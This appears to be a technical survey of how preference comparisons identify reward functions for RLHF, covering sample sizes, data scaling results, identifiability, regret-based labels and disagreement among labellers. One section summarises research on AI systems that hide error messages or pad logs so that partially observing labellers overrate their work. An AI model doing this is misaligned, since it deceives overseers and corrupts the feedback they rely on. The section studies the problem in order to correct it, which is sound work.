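These numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any pattern of independent answers. A normal approximation gives about 65 answers for a 60% preference and about 6,800 for a 51% preference. In both calculations, halving a small gap between the preference and 50% roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

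The researcher doesn't know the true rate in advance, so a bare majority isn't enough to justify a ranking. One safe rule is to rank a pair only if the observed majority exceeds 50% by at least √(ln(20) / (2n)). After 1,000 answers, this margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the researcher would rank a pair that split 540 to 460 but not one that split 530 to 470. After a million answers, the margin is about 0.12 percentage points.

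The order therefore tends to become finer as answers accumulate, but some near-ties can remain unresolved after any finite number of answers. If the options vary continuously, there are always pairs too close to resolve with the answers collected so far. An exact tie never resolves, as with a consistent labeller.

This also explains a restriction in *Recovering utility*, where Chambers and colleagues prove that the Kemeny-minimising method can also recover utility from noisy choices without a known link function. For bundles of two goods, and with a limit on how fast utility can rise, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many answers. But the guarantee assumes that the labeller's rate of correct answers exceeds 50% by some fixed margin on every pair she isn't indifferent about, however close the two options are. The Bradley–Terry model violates this assumption because its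 probabilities approach 50% as the gap shrinks.

The chance of at least one error grows with the number of pairs compared. A consistent labeller can sort 100 options in at most 573 questions. If she picks the better option only 60% of the time in every pair, the researcher would have to repeat each question about 470 times, for a total of roughly 270,000 answers, to be 95% confident that all 573 majorities are right. These answers must also be independent. A labeller who remembers her previous answer may simply repeat it, in which case asking again adds almost no information.

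A researcher can avoid asking about the same pair repeatedly by combining answers from different pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a design in which labellers compare every pair in a set of replies once, with Bradley–Terry noise. The researcher scores each reply by the share of its comparisons that it wins. With 1,000 replies, each score averages 999 answers, so by Hoeffding's inequality all the scores are almost certainly within 12 percentage points of their expected values.

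Aouad and colleagues prove that, as the number of replies grows, the expected difference in reward between the highest-scoring reply and the best one shrinks to zero. The scores may still put near-ties in the wrong order, which matters little for finding a good reply but more for recovering the order itself.

### What larger data sets have gained

When developers enlarge a preference data set, they mostly add new pairs, often from new people, and rely on the reward function to generalise between them. To test how much this helps, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of human annotators to label 300,000 pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each trained model picked the best of up to 8,192 replies to new prompts, and the large model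 scored those picks.

The improvement in score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results for that model don't establish the exact formula. Growth is slow under either formula, and on the square-root curve, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

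Growth can be this slow even if the models learned the order. In the theory behind the experiment, rewards follow a bell curve, and M comparisons involve at most 2M replies. Even someone who knew the complete order of those replies could do no better than choose the top one, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. The experiment used no human labels, so it can't show how well models trained on more data would predict people's choices.

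In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used people's judgements on a much larger scale. They built about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, by treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tracked their test loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the recorded choice.

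The effect of more data depended on the kind of test. On replies with deliberate flaws, such as factual errors or irrelevant content, loss fell steadily for models of every size. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the largest model improved consistently, while the smallest didn't improve on any test. On subjective preferences, loss quickly levelled off or rose, whether the labels came from users of the website Chatbot Arena, trained annotators or GPT-4.

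Wang and colleagues trace part of this to style. Early in training, the largest model was right on 82% of held-out forum pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. With more data, it improved on the second group and relied less on length, while some of the subjective tests still rewarded long replies. Correcting for length and formatting changed the scores on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels considerably, but they didn't improve steadily with more data, for reasons the paper leaves open.

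Accuracy on held-out forum pairs kept rising, so the models were learning more about the preferences of StackExchange voters even as their predictions for other groups stopped improving. More votes from one population can make the estimate of its preference order finer without bringing that estimate closer to another population's order.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on three existing preference data sets of different sizes and tested them on choices by Chatbot Arena users, correcting for style. The last column shows results for models first trained on the forum votes.

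| Training set | Pairs | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy, 72 billion parameters | Accuracy, 72 billion parameters, after forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Accuracy rose by about three percentage points from the smallest set to the largest, which has more than 100 times as many pairs. Size may not explain all of this gain, since the three sets also differ in their prompts and labellers. The source of the data can also affect accuracy substantially. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, accuracy on the Chatbot Arena choices was 55.1% with Reddit, 60.2% with Quora and 62.8% with StackExchange.

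In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) achieved a larger improvement with 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People checked a small part of the data, and language models used those checked examples to label more. Reward models then helped to filter the rest without more human work. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 70.6%, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models in their comparison, which had 70 billion. But the new models also started from newer language models and used more carefully selected data, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute the gains to quality as well as scale.

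None of these accuracy figures directly measures how fine the learned order is, because the test labels are noisy too. If labellers favoured one reply 70% of the time in every pair, a reward function that ranked every pair correctly would still match only 70% of individual answers. In one version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues added Bradley–Terry noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, so even the large model that defined the true rewards would have matched only 66.4% of them. A researcher would need repeated answers to the test pairs to find out whether a reward model with 70% accuracy is close to the highest accuracy the noise allows.

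## What comparisons leave undetermined about a reward function

Suppose a labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and a researcher has unlimited answers about every pair in a study. Sampling error is then gone, but several reward functions may still fit the answers equally well. The number that fit depends on which pairs the study includes and how much of each option the labeller sees.

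### Transformations that leave the answers unchanged

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for AI systems that act in steps. At each step, the system takes an action and moves from one state to another, and the reward function gives the step a number. A trajectory is a sequence of these steps, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

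Skalse and colleagues treat each kind of data as a function that maps a reward function to the answers an unlimited study would record. They list every transformation, such as doubling all the rewards, that changes the reward function but not the answers. The fewer such transformations there are, the more the data identify about the reward function.

One important transformation is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the rewards as follows:

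R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a depot over a bridge or through a tunnel, and γ is 0.5, so a reward in the second step counts half as much as one in the first. Let Φ be 8 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else.

| Step or route | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
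|---|---|---|
| Start to bridge | 0 | 4 |
| Bridge to depot | 8 | 0 |
| Start to tunnel | 3 | 3 |
| Tunnel to depot | 0 | 0 |
| Return of the bridge route | 0 + 8/2 = 4 | 4 + 0/2 = 4 |
| Return of the tunnel route | 3 | 3 |

Under both reward functions, a labeller who compares whole routes picks the bridge 73% of the time, so even a million more of these comparisons wouldn't show whether she values reaching the depot or getting onto the bridge. But if she compared only the first steps, she would pick the tunnel 95% of the time under the original rewards and the bridge 73% of the time under the shaped rewards.

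Skalse and colleagues prove what remains free for several kinds of comparison. In this table, the data that identify the most come first.

| What the labeller compares | What unlimited answers leave free |
|---|---|
| Parts of trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for steps the system can never reach, and potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
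| Lotteries over whole trajectories, without errors | Rewards for unreachable steps, the same potential shaping, and the scale of the rewards |
| Whole trajectories, without errors | At least as much as with lotteries, and possibly more |

Noisy answers identify more than error-free ones because their frequencies reveal the sizes of the gaps between returns. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. They also assume the rationality parameter is known. If the researcher did not know it, doubling every reward and halving the parameter would leave every answer's probability unchanged.

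Comparisons between parts of trajectories identify even the zero point of the rewards, because the labeller can compare a single step with an empty sequence, which has a return of zero.

Error-free comparisons of parts have no fixed place in the table. They never determine the reward's scale, and in some environments they also can't distinguish between rewards that have the same order and the same zeros. They can therefore fail to determine relative sizes that comparisons of lotteries do determine, but they can detect potential shaping that comparisons of lotteries can't. Skalse and colleagues prove that when two kinds of data each rule out something the other can't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone.

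### When the ambiguity affects behaviour

Often the researcher doesn't need to know which of the remaining reward functions is right. In the robot example, both reward functions make the bridge the better route. Potential shaping and rescaling don't change which policies are optimal, so noisy comparisons of whole trajectories are enough to find an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same.

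Error-free comparisons may not be enough to determine the best action, even if they identify the complete order of the trajectories. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that earns zero and a risky action that has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. If the prize is worth 11, the risky action earns 0.5 on average, so it is better. If the prize is worth 9, the risky action loses 0.5 on average, so the safe action is better. In both cases, an error-free labeller ranks winning first, the safe result second and losing last.

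With Bradley–Terry noise, the researcher could eventually distinguish the two prizes, but would need a great many answers. If the prize were worth 11, the labeller would mistakenly choose the safe result over the prize in about one of every 60,000 answers, and if it were worth 9, in about one of every 8,100. A lottery comparison, in which an error-free labeller chooses between the safe result and the gamble itself, is far more efficient because one answer shows which action is better.

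Ambiguity that was harmless during training can also cause problems in a new environment. Suppose a flood closes the far end of the bridge, and a robot that goes onto it has to wait there forever. Under the original rewards, with a reward of zero for waiting, the bridge is now worth zero and the tunnel is better. If the developer has learned the shaped rewards and also sets the reward for waiting to zero, the bridge is still worth 4, so the robot takes it and gets stuck. Potential shaping would give a reward of −4 for each step spent waiting, which would bring the value of the bridge down to zero. But the robot never waited on the bridge during training, so the developer could not have learned this reward from the comparisons.

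For some kinds of data, reward functions that explain the same behaviour can favour different actions once the odds change. Suppose a researcher watches an expert take the risky action, which has a 50% chance of winning, with rewards of 11 for winning and −10 for losing. Rewards of 1 and 0 would produce the same behaviour, because they also average 0.5. If the chance of winning falls to 10%, the original rewards average −7.9 and favour the safe action, while the alternative rewards average 0.1 and still favour the risky one. Skalse and colleagues prove that data with this ambiguity leave the average reward of an action unconstrained wherever the new environment changes its odds. The result assumes that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to.

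Noisy comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem for outcomes that occurred in training, because they reveal the gap between winning and losing. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Cao and colleagues showing that observing an expert in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. In the example, the expert's choice when the chance of winning is 10% would rule out one of the two reward functions.

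### A separate constant for each prompt

Potential shaping changes the return of every trajectory from the same starting state by the same amount. If labellers compare trajectories that begin in different states, Φ must be the same at all of them. Otherwise some of the probabilities would change. In RLHF for language models, the prompt plays the role of the starting state, and annotators usually compare two replies to the same prompt. Each prompt can therefore have its own constant:

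r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Suppose one prompt asks for a soup recipe and another asks for a summary of a contract, and annotators compare three replies to each prompt.

| Reply | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soup A | 2 | 2 |
| Soup B | 1 | 1 |
| Soup C | 0 | 0 |
| Contract A | 5 | −1 |
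| Contract B | 4 | −2 |
| Contract C | 3 | −3 |

Both reward functions imply that annotators pick A over B and B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time, for each prompt. But reward function 1 ranks every contract summary above every recipe, and reward function 2 does the reverse. The six replies form 15 pairs, and the annotators' answers determine the order within only the six pairs that share a prompt.

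A researcher who knew only the two separate orders could merge them into one order without ties in 20 ways. The frequencies reduce these to six, because the three summaries must move up or down together with their gaps unchanged.

For an ordinary chatbot, this ambiguity is harmless. The model has to choose between replies to the prompt it receives, and it never has to choose between a recipe and a contract summary. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal language model, given the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The method it introduces trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, show how the reward relates to the optimal model:

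r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Here π₀ and π are the probabilities of the reply under the starting model and the optimal model, and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when annotators compare two replies to that prompt. The comparisons and the optimal model both determine the reward only up to an added term that depends on the prompt alone.

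The constants matter when a developer uses one reward threshold for many prompts, such as when selecting training data. If the developer in the example keeps the three replies with the highest reward out of the six, they are all contract summaries under one reward function and all recipes under the other.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this kind of selection with 378 prompts from the HelpSteer data set. Each prompt had four replies, which annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each selected the 30% of replies they scored highest. The average rating of the selected replies was between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

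Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then generated other replies to each prompt and subtracted their average score from each candidate's score. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but replaced 23% to 50% of the selected replies. The average rating fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, and by 0.07 to 0.15 points for the three trained on ratings.

The score levels therefore contained useful information, even for models trained on comparisons that don't determine them. One likely explanation is that a reward model uses the same features for all prompts. If annotators prefer the clearer replies on each prompt, the model may learn to give clear replies a high score on every prompt. But this depends on how the model generalises, and the comparisons don't guarantee it.

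Ratings of individual replies can provide information that comparisons lack. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some models only on differences between ratings within a prompt, and others on each prompt's average rating as well. On 1,123 new prompts, the larger models trained without averages ranked 76.1% of pairs within prompts correctly, against 75.3% for those trained with averages. But the models trained with averages selected replies that annotators had rated 0.12 points higher, so accuracy within prompts alone would have favoured the worse model for this task.

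*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which the amount of noise can vary between replies. Pairwise data do not determine the level or scale of the rewards, but researchers can identify both if they also learn how likely each reply is to exceed two fixed standards of quality.

### Missing links and untested features

Comparing replies to different prompts can also determine the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both replies to answer the same prompt. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, pairs from different prompts have larger reward gaps on average, which makes the labels more reliable. But annotators would need a common standard for judging whether a recipe is better than a contract summary. Without one, their answers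 might not fit any single reward function.

A few comparisons between replies to different prompts could be enough to put all the replies on one scale. Suppose a researcher draws each reply as a point and joins every two replies that annotators compared. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model needs one fixed value for each connected group of points. With 1,000 prompts and comparisons only within them, there are at least 1,000 groups, each with its own free constant. One constant sets the overall level and doesn't affect the order. If each prompt's replies form a single group, 999 well-chosen pairs would link all the prompts, and enough answers about these pairs would determine the other constants. If annotators were unanimous about one of these pairs, the best-fitting reward gap between its two replies would be infinite.

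Comparisons can leave the weights on reply features undetermined even when they connect all the replies. Liu and colleagues describe a common design in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, and they note that comparisons identify only the weights, or combinations of weights, that affect reward differences. Suppose the reward is a times the number of correct facts plus b times the length in hundreds of words. If the reply with one more correct fact is also 100 words longer in every comparison, the comparisons identify only a + b.

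If that sum is 2, the annotators might care only about facts, with a = 2 and b = 0, or only about length, with a = 0 and b = 2. Both reward functions fit every answer, but the second would train a language model to pad its replies. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two functions, but pairs that differ only in length would. If the two replies in every pair had the same length, the data would not constrain b.

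Han and colleagues suggest labeling the pairs that most reduce the uncertainty that matters for the final language model. Generating replies costs less than paying annotators, so a developer can generate many replies to each prompt and label only the selected pairs. In their experiments, this method needed fewer labels than common alternatives to reach the same performance. But it can't identify the weight of a feature that is the same in all the replies to each prompt, because no available pair would constrain that weight.

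### If labellers judge decisions instead of rewards

The results so far assume that labellers compare summed rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people may instead judge how good the decisions in a trajectory were. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. Taking two steps towards the goal and taking two steps away from it both earn −2, so a labeller who looks only at summed rewards is indifferent. Knox and colleagues propose that labellers compare regret, which they define for steps with certain results as follows:

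regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end))

V is the highest return the robot can still earn from a given state. Moving towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and moving away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the labeller prefers the move towards the goal. If actions have uncertain results, regret measures how far each action's expected return falls short of the best available action's.

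Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the set of optimal policies, with or without noise. Optimal behaviour has zero regret and all other behaviour has more, so the top-ranked trajectories show which actions are optimal in every state.

They also prove that comparisons by summed reward lack this guarantee, even with noise, if the labeller always compares sequences of equal length. Adding 2 to the reward for every step then raises both sums equally, so none of the answers change. But the robot would now gain 1 point per step instead of losing 1, so it would avoid the goal for as long as possible. The noisy comparisons that Skalse and colleagues study rule out such a shift if some of them are between parts of trajectories with different lengths.

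If each sequence has only one step, comparisons by summed reward can't identify the discount factor. Developers of language models usually treat a whole reply as one step. Not knowing the discount factor makes no difference for a single reply, but it could matter if they used the rewards to plan a long conversation.

Regret has a disadvantage when the environment changes. Rewards of 11 and −10 for the gamble give the same regrets as rewards of 1 and zero, because each pair averages 0.5. Comparisons by regret would therefore not show which action is better at different odds, while noisy comparisons by summed reward would. To compare by regret, labellers also have to recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. However, in a delivery game that Knox and colleagues showed to crowdworkers, regret predicted the workers' preferences better than summed reward did.

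### When labellers see only part of what happened

A labeller may also judge a trajectory without seeing all of it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that installs software and a labeller who sees only a log of its work. The system can run a command that hides error messages, so when the log contains no error, the labeller has to guess what happened. She then chooses according to the return she expects on average.

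Suppose the developer ignores this and fits the reward function as if the labeller had seen everything. Lang and colleagues study the case in which each state always produces the same observation. They compare a policy that is optimal under the learned reward, but not under the true one, with a truly optimal policy that the learned reward does not favour. They prove that the first policy must have at least one of two faults. It may make the labeller overestimate its results more than the second policy does, for example by hiding errors. Or it may perform worse because it does things that keep her from underestimating its results, such as filling the log with unnecessary detail.

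Even a developer who knows exactly what the labeller believes after reading each log may be unable to identify the returns. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits all her choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G is the true return function and c is a constant. G′ can be any change that averages to zero under the labeller's beliefs for every possible log, provided that some assignment of rewards to states can produce it.

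Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system hid error messages, and the labeller considers the two cases equally likely. If she values success at 5 when no errors were hidden and 1 when they were, the expected value is 3. It would also be 3 if the two values were reversed, so she would give the same answers, but the reversed values would teach the system to hide errors. Potential shaping leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, but here the developer is missing information about what the labeller wants.

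Partial observation doesn't always cause this problem. In another example, the log shows nothing whether the system installs a package successfully or skips the installation. The labeller can't tell these cases apart, yet her choices still identify the returns up to a constant. Apart from adding a constant, the only change in returns that wouldn't affect her choices is one that no set of rewards for individual states can produce.

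When no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the developer's model of the labeller's beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated returns. Lang and colleagues also tested their approach in four settings with simulated labellers. Accounting for the labeller's beliefs led to the optimal policy in three settings, while the standard method failed in all four. The choices left the returns ambiguous in the fourth setting and in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

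More comparisons of the same logs would not remove the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues suggest letting labellers question the system about what it did, or mixing comparisons of logs with comparisons based on the full record, which take more work.

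## Labels pooled from people who disagree

Preference data sets for chatbots usually combine answers from many annotators, and developers fit one reward function to all the answers. If the data are anonymous, a researcher knows what share of people chose A over B, but not what else those people chose. Adding more people makes each share more precise, but even with exact shares, the researcher may not know which preferences produced them.

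### Different populations with the same answers

Suppose half of a population ranks three replies ABC and the other half ranks them CBA. If everyone answers consistently, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them BAC and half CAB, or if nobody has a preference and everyone flips a coin. No number of additional anonymous pairwise comparisons would distinguish these three populations, but other kinds of questions would.

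| Question | Half ABC, half CBA | Half BAC, half CAB | Everyone picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies is better? | 50–50 for every pair | 50–50 for every pair | 50–50 for every pair |
| Which of all three is best? | A 50%, C 50% | B 50%, C 50% | A, B and C 33% each |
| How often does a person repeat her answer about a pair? | Always | Always | Half the time |
| Of those who pick A over B, how many pick B over C? | All | None | Half |

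The differences matter to a developer who can offer users two replies. Offering A and C would give everyone in the ABC/CBA population their favourite, but the BAC/CAB population would need B and C.

If everyone has a fixed order without ties, pairwise choices and choices among all three replies together identify the share of people with each of the six possible orders. Anyone who picks A over B but doesn't pick A from all three must have the order CAB, so the share with this order is the share who pick A over B minus the share who pick A from all three. This gives 50% − 50% = 0 for the ABC/CBA population and 50% − 0% = 50% for the BAC/CAB population. Similar subtractions give the shares of the other orders. The answers can stay anonymous, as long as the same population answers both kinds of question.

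Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study this problem for AI training data from people with different, unrecorded preferences. Binary comparisons do not identify these preferences in their setting, but three-way choices or rankings can, assuming that the differences between people fit a particular family of models.

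Without such a restriction, asking people to choose the best option from a set may not be enough to identify the mix of preference orders once there are four options. Suppose half of a population has the order ABCD and half has BADC. In another population, half have ABDC and half have BACD. Both populations give the same proportions of answers for every pair, every set of three and the full set of four. The only difference is that people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, and D to C in the second. To tell the populations apart, the researcher has to know which answers came from the same person, or ask people for complete rankings.

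### What an even split can mean

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses disagreement about a single pair of replies, A and B. Some labellers may consistently prefer A and others B. A labeller may also answer inconsistently, or have no preference that a forced choice can record, perhaps because they consider the replies equally good or cannot compare them.

Saravanan and colleagues describe each pair with three numbers. The overall direction, μ, is the share of answers for A minus the share for B. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance across labellers of their average answers, counting an answer for A as 1 and an answer for B as −1. The third number, α, is the share of responses that would be neither A nor B if labellers could abstain.

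Anonymous forced choices identify μ. The other two numbers can take any non-negative values that satisfy these limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For example, if 70% of the answers favour A, μ is 0.4. This could happen because 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B, which gives τ = 0.84 and α = 0. It could also happen because everyone chooses A with a probability of 70%, which makes τ and α both zero. Or 40% of people might prefer A while the other 60% have no preference and split evenly when they have to choose.

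The formula assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either reply. If they tended to choose the first reply, a researcher who didn't know this could not even be sure of μ.

Saravanan and colleagues call their main result a semantic identifiability frontier. It shows what each kind of answer adds:

| Data collected | What unlimited answers identify |
|---|---|
| Anonymous forced choices | μ |
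| Anonymous choices, plus the same pair shown twice to some labellers | μ and τ |
| Choices with permission to abstain | μ and α |
| All of these | μ, τ and α |

Repeated answers can reveal persistent disagreement because people with stable preferences agree with themselves more often than with others. When a pair splits 70–30, two randomly chosen people disagree 42% of the time. If individuals also contradict themselves 42% of the time, there is no persistent disagreement, and if they never do, all the variation comes from differences between people. In general, τ is twice the gap between the rates of disagreement and self-contradiction. Labellers who repeat a remembered answer would make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

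A developer might want to average out random variation, personalise the model when people have stable differences, and ask for more information when they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three cases using pairs with the same shares of anonymous choices. With 512 forced choices per pair, a rule that used only these choices did little better than chance. Only the combination of repeated answers and abstentions reliably distinguished all three cases. The simulated labellers followed the theory's assumptions, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but can't show how well the theorem describes real people.

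Even with all three numbers, it may be unclear whether a stable disagreement comes from different values or different readings of the instructions. Repeated answers about each pair also wouldn't distinguish the ABC/CBA population from the BAC/CAB population, because everyone in both is consistent.

### How often annotators agree

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of annotators who sided with the majority in three data sets with several human judgements per pair. The last column adds the share expected if every annotator flipped a coin.

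| Data set | Pairs | Average number of annotators per pair | Average share in the majority | Share expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 69–75% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | About 65% |

If annotators chose by coin flip, the average majority share would still exceed 50%, because small groups often split unevenly by chance. Four people choosing this way would split 2–2 only 37.5% of the time. So a majority share of 74% among three or four annotators is weak evidence of agreement, while 84% among seven or eight is much stronger. The annotators in the Reddit data judged summaries, and people may agree more about summaries than about open-ended replies.

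The MultiPref figure is lower than independent coin flips would produce, possibly because of how the researchers counted ties or selected pairs. The votes still contain some information, since Kaufmann and colleagues improved a reward model by treating agreement among MultiPref annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is. But majority shares don't show how much of the remaining disagreement would persist if the same people answered again.

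### When pairwise data hide the best average

A developer who has to serve everyone with one model might choose the replies with the highest average reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) defend this goal in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They divide labellers into types and assume that everyone of the same type has the same reward function. Even unlimited comparisons identify each type's rewards only up to an added constant. If the developer tried to maximise the reward of the worst-off type, changing one type's constant could change the best reply without changing anyone's choices. Averaging avoids this problem because adding a constant to one type's rewards shifts the average for every reply equally.

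Yet anonymous comparisons don't identify the order by average reward. The following example applies their argument to two replies, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model:

| Share of labellers | How often they pick A over B | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 97% | 3.48 |
| 25% | 37% | −0.53 |
| 50% | 33% | −0.71 |
| Everyone | 50% | 0.38 on average |

The pooled answers split evenly even though A has the higher average reward, and they would still split evenly if A and B swapped rewards. This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the reward gap grows, so a strong preference can add a lot to the average reward while changing the choice frequency only slightly. Shirali and colleagues extend the argument to longer lists, in which every pair splits 50–50 and any option could have the highest average.

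They also prove that the problem doesn't depend on the logistic curve. In any population, multiplying everyone's rewards by 100 and then adding indifferent people until the original group is only 1% of the total leaves the average rewards unchanged, but makes at least 99% of the answers coin flips. Larger multipliers, with correspondingly more indifferent people, bring the data as close to 50–50 as one likes, whatever the order of the averages. So no fixed number of anonymous answers can guarantee better-than-chance odds of finding the right order.

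The pooled answers can also clearly favour the option with the lower average value. In another of their examples, 90% of labellers prefer one reply by 0.5, while 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The alternative is better by 0.6 on average, but about 56% of pooled answers favour the first reply. Collecting more answers would only make the researcher more certain of the majority's choice.

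How serious this is depends on whether average reward is the right goal. Bradley–Terry gaps are larger for people who answer more consistently, so the average gives them more weight. Someone who never contradicts herself could outweigh everyone else. Shirali and colleagues call how to combine rewards a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

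### Majorities that form a cycle

A researcher could avoid comparing strengths of preference between people by ranking A above B whenever most labellers prefer A. But majority preferences can form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle, even if every labeller has a consistent order. Suppose three labellers have the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

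A reward function represents the majority if it gives the higher reward to the majority's choice in every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no pair is tied, such a function exists if and only if the majority's choices contain no cycle. In a cycle, such as when the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, A would need a higher reward than itself. Without a cycle, the majority's choices rank all the options, and numbering them from worst to best gives the rewards.

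Checking every set of three options is enough to find out whether there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, the cycle of three is A, C and D. The same step shortens any longer cycle.

Cycles are fairly rare with three options. Liu, Long and colleagues drew random population shares for the six possible orders, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. Cycles become more likely with more options. If at least three labellers each pick an order at random, the chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows. Liu, Long and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which some options are more popular than others, provided the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

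These results assume that each labeller's order is drawn independently from a particular distribution, but real disagreement may have a structure that prevents cycles. Suppose an odd number of labellers disagree only about the ideal length of a reply, and each prefers whichever reply is closer to their own ideal. The majority then agrees with the labeller with the median ideal on every pair, so its order is transitive. A single cycle also rules out a reward function that matches the majority on every pair, even if a reward function could match it on almost every other pair.

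More data can make the resulting order coarser. Suppose a population is split equally among people with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. After a few votes, a researcher might rank A above B and B above C, and wait for more evidence about A and C. With more votes, the researcher will grow more certain that people prefer C to A by two to one, which completes a cycle. A researcher who drops every ranking that belongs to a cycle will then lose the rankings of A over B and B over C. More votes won't remove the cycle, because it comes from disagreement in the population and not from noise.

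### What a fitted reward measures

Fitting one Bradley–Terry reward function produces a complete order even if the majority's preferences don't form one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a reward function that can give every reply its own number, the fitted rewards rank replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers it to another reply drawn at random from those used for comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought this result to RLHF in 2023, although parts of it are much older.

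The proof compares each reply's actual win rate with the rate the fitted model predicts. If a reply wins 65% of its comparisons and the model predicts 60%, raising its reward improves the fit. The two rates are therefore equal for every reply at the best fit. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so ranking replies by reward gives the same order as ranking them by win rate.

If all labellers share one reward function and follow the Bradley–Terry model, this is also the order of their true rewards. When people disagree, it can differ from the order by average reward. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of people who judge summaries:

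| Summary | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Reward for group 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

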